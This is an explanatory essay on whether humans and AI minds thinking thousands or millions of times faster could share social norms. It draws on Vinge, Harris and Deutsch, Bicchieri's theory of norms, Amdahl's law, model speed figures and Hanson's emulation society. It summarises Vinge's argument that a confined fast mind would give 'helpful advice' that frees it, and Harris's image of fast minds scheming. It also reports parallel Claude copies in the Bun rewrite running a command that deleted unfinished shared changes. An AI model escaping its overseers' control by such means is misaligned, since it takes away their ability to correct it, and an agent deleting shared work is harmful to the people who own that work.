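# Shared norms between humans and artificial minds that think far faster

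## The question and the terms it uses

Human societies hold together partly through norms, which are rules people follow because they expect others to follow them and to think everyone should. Whether artificial minds could come under the same norms as people is a question for philosophy, economics and game theory as much as for computer science. Speed makes the question harder, because a machine capable of all the thinking a person can do might think thousands or millions of times faster. It is not obvious that two groups living at such different speeds could belong to one society.

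In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), the transcript of a podcast conversation between Sam Harris and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, Deutsch argues that artificial intelligences would be people, that they would start out with human culture, and that the fear of their getting away from us is the fear parents have always had about wayward children. In reply, Harris imagines teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents but are no cleverer. Each week they were left alone would give them 20,000 years to scheme, and in that time their interests and goals could move a long way from ours.

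The speedup factor, *s*, is the number of seconds of thinking a mind does while a human does one. Subjective time, the amount of thinking that fits into an interval, is *s* multiplied by clock time. If *s* is 1,000,000, one week of clock time is a million weeks of subjective time, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounded up.

The choice of factor matters much more than the rounding. At *s* = 1,000, the same week comes to about nineteen years, and the parents would return to grown children. At a million, the week would last longer than writing, farming or cities have existed. Harris's set-up also leaves the teenagers alone with one another for the whole week, and that isolation may matter as much as the speed. Deutsch replied that humans could keep up by using the same hardware.

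### Where the worry came from

The figure of a million is older than the podcast. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity, meaning a point past which our existing models of human affairs stop working. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983.

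In the essay, Vinge used the difference in speed to argue that confining such machines would fail. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them, physically or by rules, and using their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their own houses, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Those years would be only a minute or two for the masters.

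Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity, a difference in the quality of thought, would matter more, and he doubted that speed could ever produce it. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run very fast, would add up to one human insight. Harris's teenagers are weakly superhuman in this sense, which makes them the cleaner test for shared norms. If fast and slow minds of the same quality cannot live under common rules, minds that also differ in quality have little chance of doing so.

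Vinge was mostly asking whether humans could keep a faster mind confined, and masters and prisoners do not form a society. But he did mention one possible norm for the two to share, which he credited from memory to the mathematician I. J. Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge liked the rule but reported that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it was, and still is, hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

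### Minds and cultures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine mind that can do the full range of thinking a person can, though writers define the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, drawn from a century of research on human intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. One of the ten is speed, which includes reading rate and reaction time. A machine could reach the full score at human pace, and running a million times faster would not raise it.

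*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way and that how fast a system adapts to new tasks is a better measure. The term "AGI" has also spread well beyond technical papers, and its meaning has become looser, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The question about norms is what would follow if a machine had the full range of human abilities and ran much faster, so answering it doesn't require deciding whether Astra is AGI.

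An emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", is a hypothetical artificial mind made by copying a human brain into software. Its speed would depend on its hardware. Emulations are useful to think about because they would begin with a particular person's memories, loyalties and manners. An emulation of a Norwegian, for example, would know from the start how Norwegians queue, so any later trouble sharing norms with Norwegians could not come from an unfamiliar starting point. An AGI built in some other way might not start with human norms.

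Culture is the norms, knowledge and values that members of a group learn from one another. Small children already pick up the rules of their community and enforce them on others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Deutsch thinks an artificial mind would also have to start by learning the culture of its makers, because they have no other culture to give it. Speed could weaken that shared culture, because a fast mind would have far more time to learn from other fast minds than from people.

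### What counts as a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms is precise enough to try applying to machines. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), she defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think they ought to. The people who matter make up a person's reference network. Beliefs about what others do are called empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others approve of are called normative expectations.

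A queue for cinema tickets has all the parts of a norm. A man walks to the back of the line because he sees other people do so, because he believes they would think badly of him if he pushed in, and because, given those expectations, he would rather wait than push. His preference depends on the expectations, so once everyone is shoving towards the counter he will probably shove too, even if he still thinks queues are an excellent idea. The disapproval is real. Bicchieri reports that when the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into lines at ticket counters, people reacted very negatively in more than half of the cases, from dirty looks to physical shoves.

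Queuing is a norm about time. It treats everyone as equally important, and anyone may have to wait. But a ten-minute wait would last nineteen years for a mind with a speedup factor of a million. That mind might fairly ask whether it is giving up the same thing as the man in front of it.

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, states the conditions more formally. Take a rule *R* for a certain type of situation, and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of individuals who each meet two conditions:

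1. The individual knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of that type.
2. The individual prefers to follow *R* in those situations, on condition that he or she believes
   - that enough of *P* follows it, and
   - that enough of *P* expects him or her to follow it, and may also be ready to punish or reward.

People who meet these conditions are conditional followers. They become actual followers only when they believe that enough others are following the norm. A norm can therefore exist in a population that is not following it, and a norm that everyone follows can lapse without anyone changing their mind about its merits.

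Bicchieri thinks we need norms where interests conflict but everyone could still gain by cooperating. Her standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Someone who cares only about those payoffs defects whatever the other player does. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated last. This player does best by matching the other's move, so the norm turns a conflict into a coordination problem, where the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

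Conventions are easier to keep than norms. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly because nobody wants to be the only driver on the wrong side. A norm usually leaves some temptation to cheat, so somebody has to enforce it. A person who holds a moral rule will keep it, at least in principle, whatever other people do.

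We can ask whether a machine has a norm in this sense without first settling whether it is conscious, which Harris was unsure about even for a superintelligent machine. The definition refers to beliefs and preferences, but Bicchieri treats both as dispositions, which show in what an agent would do in different circumstances. To find out whether someone's honesty is conditional, for example, we ask whether he would still tell the truth if everyone else lied. We can ask the same about a machine and test the answer. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to the whole approach because he thinks no theory can build norms out of the attitudes of individuals. He may be right about what norms ultimately are, but expectations would still have to hold despite the gap in speed, whatever underlies them.

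The reference network looks like the harder requirement. A norm covers humans and AGIs together only if each group cares what the other does and thinks. AGIs that had spent 19,000 years mostly interacting with one another might follow very strict norms but not care about people's opinions.

### Three questions in one

The question "Could humans and AGIs share a culture?" can mean at least three things, and people often mistake arguments about one for arguments about another.

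The question can be about understanding. Harris worried about minds that would relate to us as we relate to chickens, and would be unable to link up with our way of thinking. Deutsch's answer relies on the universality of computation, the principle that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other can, given enough memory and time. If brains are such computers, slow minds can in principle think any thought a fast mind can, though they may need a very long time or better hardware. Understanding may also matter less than it seems. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor to an online debate suggested that people could predict some of what vastly greater minds would do while understanding almost nothing of their thoughts. That would be enough to form an empirical expectation about the greater minds' behavior, but not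 to know what they approve of.

The question can also be about values, meaning whether both groups would care about the same things. Universality does not help answer it, as Harris got Deutsch to agree. Deutsch holds that minds must be able, in principle, to understand each other, but he claims only that AGIs can turn out well "if we play our cards right". Vinge was gloomier, or perhaps just more puzzled. He suspected that the new era would not fit the old frame of good and evil at all, because that frame is based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them.

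The question can also be whether both groups could keep the same rules while valuing different things. An older school of sociology implies that they could not. Talcott Parsons held that social order rests on a common system of values, which people absorb in childhood until it becomes part of their personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the problems with that theory. What people personally think is right is often a poor guide to what they do. In the 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere found widespread hostility to Chinese people in Americans' attitudes but tolerance in their behaviour. New norms can also form quickly among strangers, who have had no time to absorb values from one another. Bicchieri goes further and argues that people can conform to a norm without valuing it at all, and that a norm most people privately dislike can survive as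 long as each of them thinks the others approve.

The evidence against Parsons comes from humans, who have similar bodies, lifespans and speeds of thought even when they have little else in common. It shows that humans can share rules without sharing values, but leaves open how much this depends on their thinking at similar speeds. Keeping the same rules does require some understanding, since each side has to recognise when a rule is broken. Shared values would also not be enough to produce shared rules, since two groups could both care about fairness and still have no agreed rule on how long a fair wait is.

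People in this debate disagree partly about which of these questions is the important one. Deutsch holds that culture can bridge the gap, because AGIs would start within our culture and people could keep pace with them. Harris holds that the difference in speed alone could make the two groups diverge, however well they began. Others hold that humans and AGIs need only shared laws, not shared values.

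## What thinking a million times faster means

Harris's worry depends on how much thinking the faster group does between contacts with people. The table shows how long three ordinary human delays would last for a fast mind at different values of the speedup factor, *s*.

| Clock time | *s* = 10 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's one-minute reply | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
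| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 3.3 days | 11 months | 913 years |
| A parliamentary term (5 years) | 50 years | 5,000 years | 5 million years |

Even the first column would strain a shared society. With elections every five years, a citizen with a speedup factor of 10 would wait fifty years of its own time between votes. At a factor of a thousand, the wait would be about as long as recorded history, and at a million it would be longer than the genus *Homo* has existed. For humans, a year of the fast mind's time would take about five weeks at *s* = 10, just under nine hours at *s* = 1,000, and 32 seconds at *s* = 1,000,000.

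These figures are upper limits on how much thinking the fast mind could do, and it need not reach them. Unlike a person waiting in a queue, a program can pause and resume when the reply arrives.

### One fast mind or many copies

Suppose one company runs a thousand copies of a human-speed AGI for a week, and another runs a single copy at *s* = 1,000. Each gets about nineteen years of work done, so their throughput, the total work done per unit of clock time, is the same. A report that AI did years of work in a week could describe either company. But each of the thousand copies has lived through only a week, while the fast copy has had nineteen years in which to change its mind. Harris's teenagers are like the fast copy.

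The two companies would also do well at different tasks. Anders Sandberg's 2018 paper on the limits and effects of faster computing, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, uses the example of adding up a list of numbers. To add 1,024 numbers, one processor has to do 1,023 additions one after another. With 512 processors, every pair can be added at once, which leaves 512 totals, then 256, and so on until the answer arrives after ten rounds. Predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity does not split up like this, because each position depends on the one before. Every task has a longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last, which Sandberg calls the critical path. Extra copies cannot shorten this chain, but a faster mind can finish it sooner if the steps consist of thinking.

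The hardware's owner would have to choose between running emulations faster and running more of them. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) explains Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power and costs about twice as much. By that rule, one emulation at a million times human speed would need as much computing power as a million at human speed. The single fast emulation would need far less memory, because an emulation uses about the same amount at any speed.

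Hanson therefore expects emulations to run at many different speeds, depending on their jobs. Slowing one down saves money until memory becomes the main cost, which he estimates happens somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Humans in such a society would be much slower than some emulations and much faster than others.

### Amdahl's law

Most tasks contain some part that does not get faster. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If *f* is the share of the original time that cannot be shortened, and everything else goes *s* times faster, then

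overall speedup = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

Amdahl was writing about adding processors, but the same arithmetic applies to a faster mind.

Suppose a project takes a biologist 100 hours, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for cells to grow, so that *f* is 10%. At *s* = 10, the thinking takes 9 hours and the cells still take 10, so the project finishes in 19 hours, about 5.3 times sooner. At *s* = 1,000, the thinking takes 5.4 minutes and the project finishes 9.9 times sooner. At *s* = 1,000,000, the thinking takes a third of a second, but the overall gain is still just short of 10, which no value of *s* can exceed. Going from a thousand to a million saves only about five minutes, and the 10-hour wait for the cells then lasts over 1,100 years in the fast mind's own time.

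The whole project could run anywhere near a million times faster only if the slow part were tiny. If waiting took one millionth of the original time, which is 0.36 seconds in 100 hours, the project would run only half a million times faster.

### Where the million comes from

The figure of a million usually comes from comparing neurons with processors. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while the clock in an ordinary processor ticks a few billion times a second, a ratio of a few million.

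Comparing neurons with other components gives different ratios. Sandberg notes that semiconductor and optical switches can change state in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, which would make the ratio a billion. He also gives a limit for computing with molecules of about 10<sup>15</sup> changes a second, above which the energy involved starts to break chemical bonds. Dividing that limit by the firing rate of a neuron gives a trillion. We can't infer how much faster a machine would think from the speed of its components alone, whether the ratio is a trillion or a million.

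What the argument leaves out is how many steps a thought takes. For a brain and a machine having the same thought,

*s* = (machine's switching rate / brain's switching rate) × (brain's steps / machine's steps)

where the steps are those that have to happen one after another. Suppose the machine ticks three billion times a second, so that the ratio of switching rates is three million. If it needs 1,000 ticks to do what a brain does in one round of firing, *s* is 3,000. If it needs three million ticks, it thinks no faster than a person. Brains get by on few rounds because billions of neurons work at the same time, whereas a processor may have to work through the same job piece by piece. A laptop already switches millions of times faster than a neuron, and nobody thinks it has lived through geological ages since breakfast.

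The figure of a million is a guess about how efficient some future design might be. Physics does not seem to rule it out. Sandberg estimated that computers in 2018 switched about 100,000 times more slowly than molecular matter would allow.

### What stays slow

The world around a mind with a very high speedup factor would not speed up with it. Signals, for example, already travel at or near the speed of light and will not get any faster. At *s* = 1,000,000, light covers only 300 metres in a subjective second, so it would seem slower to such a mind than sound seems to us. If the mind needed its parts to exchange signals within a tenth of a subjective second, it would have to fit inside a building, with its parts no more than about 30 metres apart, or half that if each signal needed an answer.

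Fast minds would also experience long delays when communicating over a distance. Sandberg puts the speed of signals in optical fibre at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least about 50 milliseconds. For a mind sped up a million times, that is about 15 hours. Two such minds on opposite sides of the Atlantic would be in contact about as often as people who answer letters the next day. "The machines" in Harris's story might be many small groups, each in quick contact only with its neighbours.

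Machinery is slower still, because a controller's command has to reach the moving part, the part has to respond, and news of the result has to come back. Sandberg estimates the delay as (2/*v* + *K*) × *L*, where *L* is the machine's size, *v* is the signal's speed and *K* measures how sluggish the machine is. The delay grows with size, so fast minds would do best with small tools close at hand. A robot arm that takes one second to lift a cup would take eleven and a half days of subjective time at *s* = 1,000,000.

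Information about the world also arrives at a rate that faster thinking doesn't change. Sandberg writes that "to fast sensors, the world is dim and noisy". If a mind a million times faster than ours refreshed its camera image as often, in its own time, as our vision does in ours, each frame would receive a millionth of the light. At some point, random variation in the few arriving photons would obscure the image.

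A fast mind cannot react to something that has not happened yet. The control unit of a car's airbag decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and Sandberg notes that faster computing has since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. To decide much earlier, the unit would have to act on less evidence and would produce more false alarms. Likewise, nobody can find out whether a neighbour keeps promises before a promise falls due, however much they think in the meantime.

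Experiments similarly limit how fast science can advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. It predicts uneven gains, because mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while drug development and high-energy physics depend on slow or expensive experiments. The paper compares the experience to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

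The paper also cautions against relying too heavily on Amdahl's law, because the slow share of a task is not fixed. Researchers with an enormous supply of thinking could get more from old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and choose the remaining ones far more carefully. The biologist's ten hours of waiting might shrink to two if someone thought hard enough about which cells to grow. This seems right, so a calculation like the one above gives a limit for one way of doing a task, and a cleverer way may beat it.

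Even by the paper's own estimates, progress speeds up much less than the amount of thinking grows. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold over a decade and yields a little over 300 years of progress, about thirty times the normal rate, before any allowance for physical experiments. Progress lags behind effort because later discoveries tend to be harder and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Most of the growth in effort would come from running more and better AIs rather than from running each one faster.

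### How fast today's models are

Today's language models give a rough idea of the current value of *s*. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read it silently at roughly 240.

The *LLM Leaderboard* from the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares more than 250 models. In autumn 2026, shortly before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra joined the list, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generated between 67 and 94 tokens a second. The fastest model, Celeris-1, generated 1,581 tokens a second but had no intelligence score.

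Special hardware can make a capable model much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as fourteen times the standard speed. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Cerebras had also reached 981 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese model.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
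|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 20 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | 27 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 290 | 180 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 470 | 300 |

These rates show that we can infer little about how fast a mind thinks from the speed of its switches. A chip that ticks two billion times a second goes through about thirty million ticks for each token at GPT-6 Astra's pace.

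The Ultrafast result is the closest here to a pure change in *s*, since the same model does the same thinking in less time. It fits what Vinge meant by a weakly superhuman mind, except that the comparison is with the model's own ordinary speed rather than a human's. Customers can already buy a smaller speedup of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

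Writing speed is still a doubtful measure of thinking speed, because people do a lot of thinking that they never put into words, and the amount of thought per token varies. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra at its highest setting used 54 million tokens on the firm's set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 73 million.

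The strongest models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can seem slow to someone waiting. Astra took an average of 19 minutes per task, and more than three and a half minutes to begin its answer. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, the top model, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, took over 41 minutes per task.

With those reservations, the leading models write about 20 to 30 times faster than people speak, and special hardware can raise that to a few hundred times. Going from 28 times speaking speed to a million times would require a further speedup of more than 35,000 times.

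### Years of work in days

Some results from 2026 seem to show a much larger gap, because AI systems finished in days work that people had expected to take years. These projects' records are detailed enough to separate the effect of each agent's speed from that of the number of agents.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner thought the job would take a small team of engineers a full year. It took 11 days, about 33 times faster in calendar time.

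At one stage 64 copies of Claude were working at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute together, or 20 each. Willison (2026) quotes 690 million output tokens for the whole project. Spread over 11 days, that is about 730 tokens a second, a rate one copy of a model on the fastest hardware could have matched alone. If all 64 copies had run throughout, each would have averaged 11 tokens a second, only three or four times the speed of speech. Presumably many were idle or waiting much of the time.

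The copies also interfered with one another. About two minutes into the full run, one copy used a command that sets aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another used the command that restores them, and then came a command that deletes them. Sumner had to forbid all such commands because giving each copy its own set of files would have filled the disk.

Writing the code took only a small part of the time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that it took about two days, followed by about twelve hours of fixing around 1,600 compile errors. Much of the remaining time went into making the program pass its tests and tidying it up. If the first draft had taken no time, the job would still have lasted about nine days, and the speedup over a human team would have risen only from 33 times to about 40 times.

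Coordination mattered as much when dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next.

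The largest of these efforts dealt with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that they can, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents.

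Comparing ninety years with 88 hours would badly overstate how fast the machines worked. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the proof relied heavily on a method that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. By 2023 they had shown that a related set of equations, for fluids without friction, breaks down under an irregular outside force. The remaining step was to get the same effect with a smooth force. OpenAI's staff also steered the work by giving the agents a solution to an easier problem, which a group of nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours, and by passing useful ideas between groups.

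The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, or about 410,000 a second. More than 120,000 people would have to talk without a break to match that rate. Nearly all of that speed comes from the number of agents. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, some twelve times the speed of speech. If most of them joined only after the first 50 hours, each wrote about 95 tokens a second, which is still an ordinary speed for a leading model.

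Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well because agents can try many approaches at once and don't have to wait for cells to grow. Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens on average, or nearly ten million words. A person would need about 135 eight-hour days to say that many words aloud, so by that measure the average agent did roughly half a working year of work. A single mind thinking a million times faster than a person would have had 10,000 years of thinking time in the same period.

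## How fast and slow minds could talk

If two people each spend a minute on a reply, one exchange (a message and its answer) takes two minutes. If one of them thought a thousand times faster, the exchange would still take just over a minute, because the other person would still need a minute to reply. Sandberg notes that, in general, the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction. He thinks this affects society as well as efficiency, because people must be able to respond to each other meaningfully to have relations at all.

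This is Amdahl's law applied to conversation, with the slow party's reply as the part that cannot be shortened. If that reply takes *h* seconds, and the fast party's takes *m* seconds of subjective time, then

length of one exchange = *h* + *m* / *s*

If a person takes 60 seconds to reply, and a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster does the same amount of thinking for its own reply, the exchange takes 60.06 seconds, and the fast mind spends 99.9% of it waiting. Two minds of that speed could have 500 such exchanges with each other in the same time, or half a million if they thought 1,000,000 times faster than a person.

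A fast mind with work to do therefore has a reason to deal mostly with other fast minds. Sandberg mentions milder examples from ordinary life, such as organisations that sideline slow responders and engineers who design systems to make as few requests as possible to their slow parts. This can happen without anyone disliking the slow party. But a norm covers only those who care what the others do and think, and fast minds that seldom spoke to people would have few chances to find out.

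### Ways round the wait

The simplest remedy is for the fast mind to pause until the reply arrives. This suits people, who would notice nothing odd about the conversation, but a machine that regularly talked to people would repeatedly fall behind other machines. During an hour-long conversation with a person, colleagues that had not paused would live through six weeks at *s* = 1,000, or 114 years at *s* = 1,000,000.

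An AGI could instead do other work between replies. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described the large computers of the time as too fast and too costly for one person to think with in real time, and proposed that each computer divide its time among many users. By the formula above, an AGI at *s* = 1,000 could hold about a thousand conversations at once, and one at *s* = 1,000,000 could talk to everybody in a large city. People might not mind sharing an AGI, since they already share doctors and teachers.

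Licklider's computer, though, would learn nothing from its other users. An AGI at *s* = 1,000 that kept learning would gain 17 hours of other experience during each one-minute reply from a person. It could look up exactly what it had asked, but its reason for asking might have changed by then.

An AGI could also run a slow copy of itself that does nothing but talk with the person. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagined emulations that split off short-lived copies for errands such as standing in line at the motor vehicle office. If the computing power needed is proportional to speed, a human-speed copy of a mind at *s* = 1,000 needs a thousandth of the original's computing power, plus its own memory.

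Hanson assumes that nobody can merge two emulations once their experiences have diverged, so afterwards the copy could only report back to the original, like an ambassador. People might become good friends with the copy and remain strangers to the original. If the copy made a promise, the original might reasonably ask whether it was bound, since it had not agreed to the promise, which was based on what it had believed six weeks earlier.

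On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests lending the slower party faster hardware for the length of the conversation. If running twice as fast costs twice as much, an hour of subjective thinking costs the same at any speed, because faster hardware is needed for less time. A mind sped up 21 times would finish an hour's meeting in under three minutes. Apart from the cost of moving between machines, both parties benefit because neither has to wait. A person with a biological brain cannot use this method. Deutsch's answer to Harris, that humans could keep up by using the same hardware, assumes that people could move at least some of their thinking onto it.

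A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that minds of different speeds would come to rely on messages more than on live talk, much as people use texts and online posts. In the age of sail, merchants, families and governments dealt with one another by post, even though a letter from London to Calcutta and its answer could take about a year. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would experience about the same wait for a person who replied within nine hours, so letters could still work. They would hardly work at *s* = 1,000,000, because the person would have to answer in 32 seconds to keep the wait to a year, and an answer sent the next day would arrive after 2,700 subjective years.

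A fast machine talking with a person would have the same problem as a letter writer, who has to guess what will have changed before the answer comes and may need another exchange to clear up a single ambiguity. The person would instead get an answer almost at once, but it might contain months of thought and be hard to get through. Someone reading at ordinary speed for eight hours would cover about 115,000 words, roughly one long book, and a mind that had spent months on its reply could easily write more.

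### Hanson's society of many speeds

Hanson gives the most detailed account of what a society of minds at different speeds might be like, in his talk, on his blog and in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that brain emulations arrive before any other human-level AI, that nobody knows how to merge or redesign them, and that companies compete with little regulation. He uses ordinary economics to work out what follows.

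Robin Hanson's argument begins with the rule that an emulation's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, which he bases on the brain's use of many slow cells working at once. On Overcoming Bias, he guesses that the rule holds up to about a million times human speed. Beyond that, each gain in speed costs more than the last, up to a limit of perhaps a billion times human speed.

Emulations would choose speeds within this range partly to suit their conversations. Those that often talk to one another would benefit from matching speeds, so Hanson expects them to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below. A thousand times human speed would be typical. Emulations that often talk to humans would run near human speed.

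Distance would also keep the groups apart. Hanson puts the fastest human reaction time at about a tenth of a second, and people meeting in virtual reality would not notice a shorter delay. Light can travel 15,000 kilometres and back in that time. For minds running *s* times faster than humans, the greatest distance for a live conversation is therefore 15,000 kilometres divided by *s*, which matches the figures in his talk and book.

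| Speedup factor | Clock time for one subjective year | Greatest distance for live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 days | 1,000 km |
| 256 | 34 hours | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 15 km |
| 16 million | 2 seconds | 1 metre |

The faster emulations would mostly crowd into city centres, on the most expensive land, with slower ones around them.

Hanson imagines a company of 341 employees, with one boss for every four people at each level. The managers near the top spend most of their time in meetings and still struggle to coordinate the firm. He replaces the top 21 with a single emulation running 21 times faster, which would cost about the same and remove the need for meetings among them. Its subordinates would speed up temporarily to meet with it. He also expects leaders to be fast because out-thinking the other side is most useful in the most important negotiations.

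Hanson expects that when emulations of different speeds meet, the faster one will be harder to read. He gives little argument for this on Overcoming Bias, but a mind running a thousand times faster would have about an hour to prepare an expression that its partner saw for four seconds, and another hour to study its partner's face. In the companies he imagines, subordinates might have to give the boss direct access to their emotional expressions through the hardware, while the boss kept its own feelings hidden.

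Fast emulations would also tend to be richer, to have lived longer in subjective years, to win arguments and to be in charge. People already treat most of these as marks of high status, so he expects emulations to look up to speed itself. Because speeds would fall into clusters, the result would be a class system.

If these predictions are right, the outcome would be bad for people. The emulations that deal with humans would run slowly and have low status, so the minds that people got to know would have little influence over the rest.

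Humans could benefit from not being the only slow minds, though. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that an emulation's useful career might last a subjective century, after which it would have to retire to a slower speed. A fast emulation that expected to reach retirement would have a selfish reason to care how its society treated slow minds, which might have made kindness from superior minds easier for Vinge's sceptical friends to believe in.

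### How much depends on copied brains

A critic writing for Econlib (2016) complained that Hanson tacitly assumes throughout his analysis that emulations are just as human as we are. The critic thought an author who was agnostic about this would have given about half the book to biological humans, who get around 2% of it. The complaint is mainly about the philosophy of mind, but it also raises the practical question of which of these predictions would hold for an AGI not copied from a person.

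The slowest participant would still set the pace, whatever kinds of minds took part. The tendency to cluster is less certain. Emulations inherit the human liking for live conversation, but an AGI might be content with messages, or with shared records like the map that the Claude agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

The rule that cost is proportional to speed is based on how brains work, and today's language models may not follow it. If the price of Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode is per token, as is usual, customers pay double to get the same words sooner. Under Hanson's rule, the words would cost the same at either speed. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but the same thinking could turn out to cost more when it is done faster.

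Hanson's companies benefit from fast bosses partly because emulations can share knowledge only by talking. AGIs that could read one another's memories would need fewer meetings, though something would still have to choose between conflicting plans. Whether a fast machine's reasoning stays secret seems to depend on the machine's design. People could require it to keep inspectable records of its reasoning, which would reverse the arrangement between Hanson's bosses and subordinates.

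The predictions about status depend most on human psychology. An AGI without human instincts might attach no more prestige to speed than we attach to typing quickly. It might also have no reason to retire. Hanson expects emulations to retire because brains grow inflexible with experience, and a machine that stayed flexible could stay fast indefinitely. It would then lose the selfish reason to be kind to slow minds, which was the most encouraging part of the scenario.

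### People working with agents now

AI agents already work alongside people, and the agent is sometimes slower. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports on CowPilot, a system that lets a person step in while an AI agent does a task on the web. In standard tasks, the agent's work took 93.1 seconds on average and the person's interventions took 23.9. The agent did most of the work, so these figures don't compare their speeds directly, but each of its steps came with a delay. Participants were neutral on whether the agent had saved them time.

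In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants had to follow a web page and the agent's explanations of its actions at the same time. Seven could not keep up and paused the agent to take things in at their own pace. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) describes an agent that made suggestions while people were still writing. Participants generally thought this felt more human, and one liked the instant feedback. But the pop-ups broke people's concentration, and the suggestions often missed the point because the agent had only the words written so far, not the writer's plan.

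Designers can limit how often a machine speaks. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) put an AI teammate into the online chats of 17 student teams and limited it to about 30% of the turns so that it would not crowd out the students. Every team had the same limit, so the study cannot show how much difference the limit made. Limiting the number of turns also does not limit how much thinking the AI does for each one.

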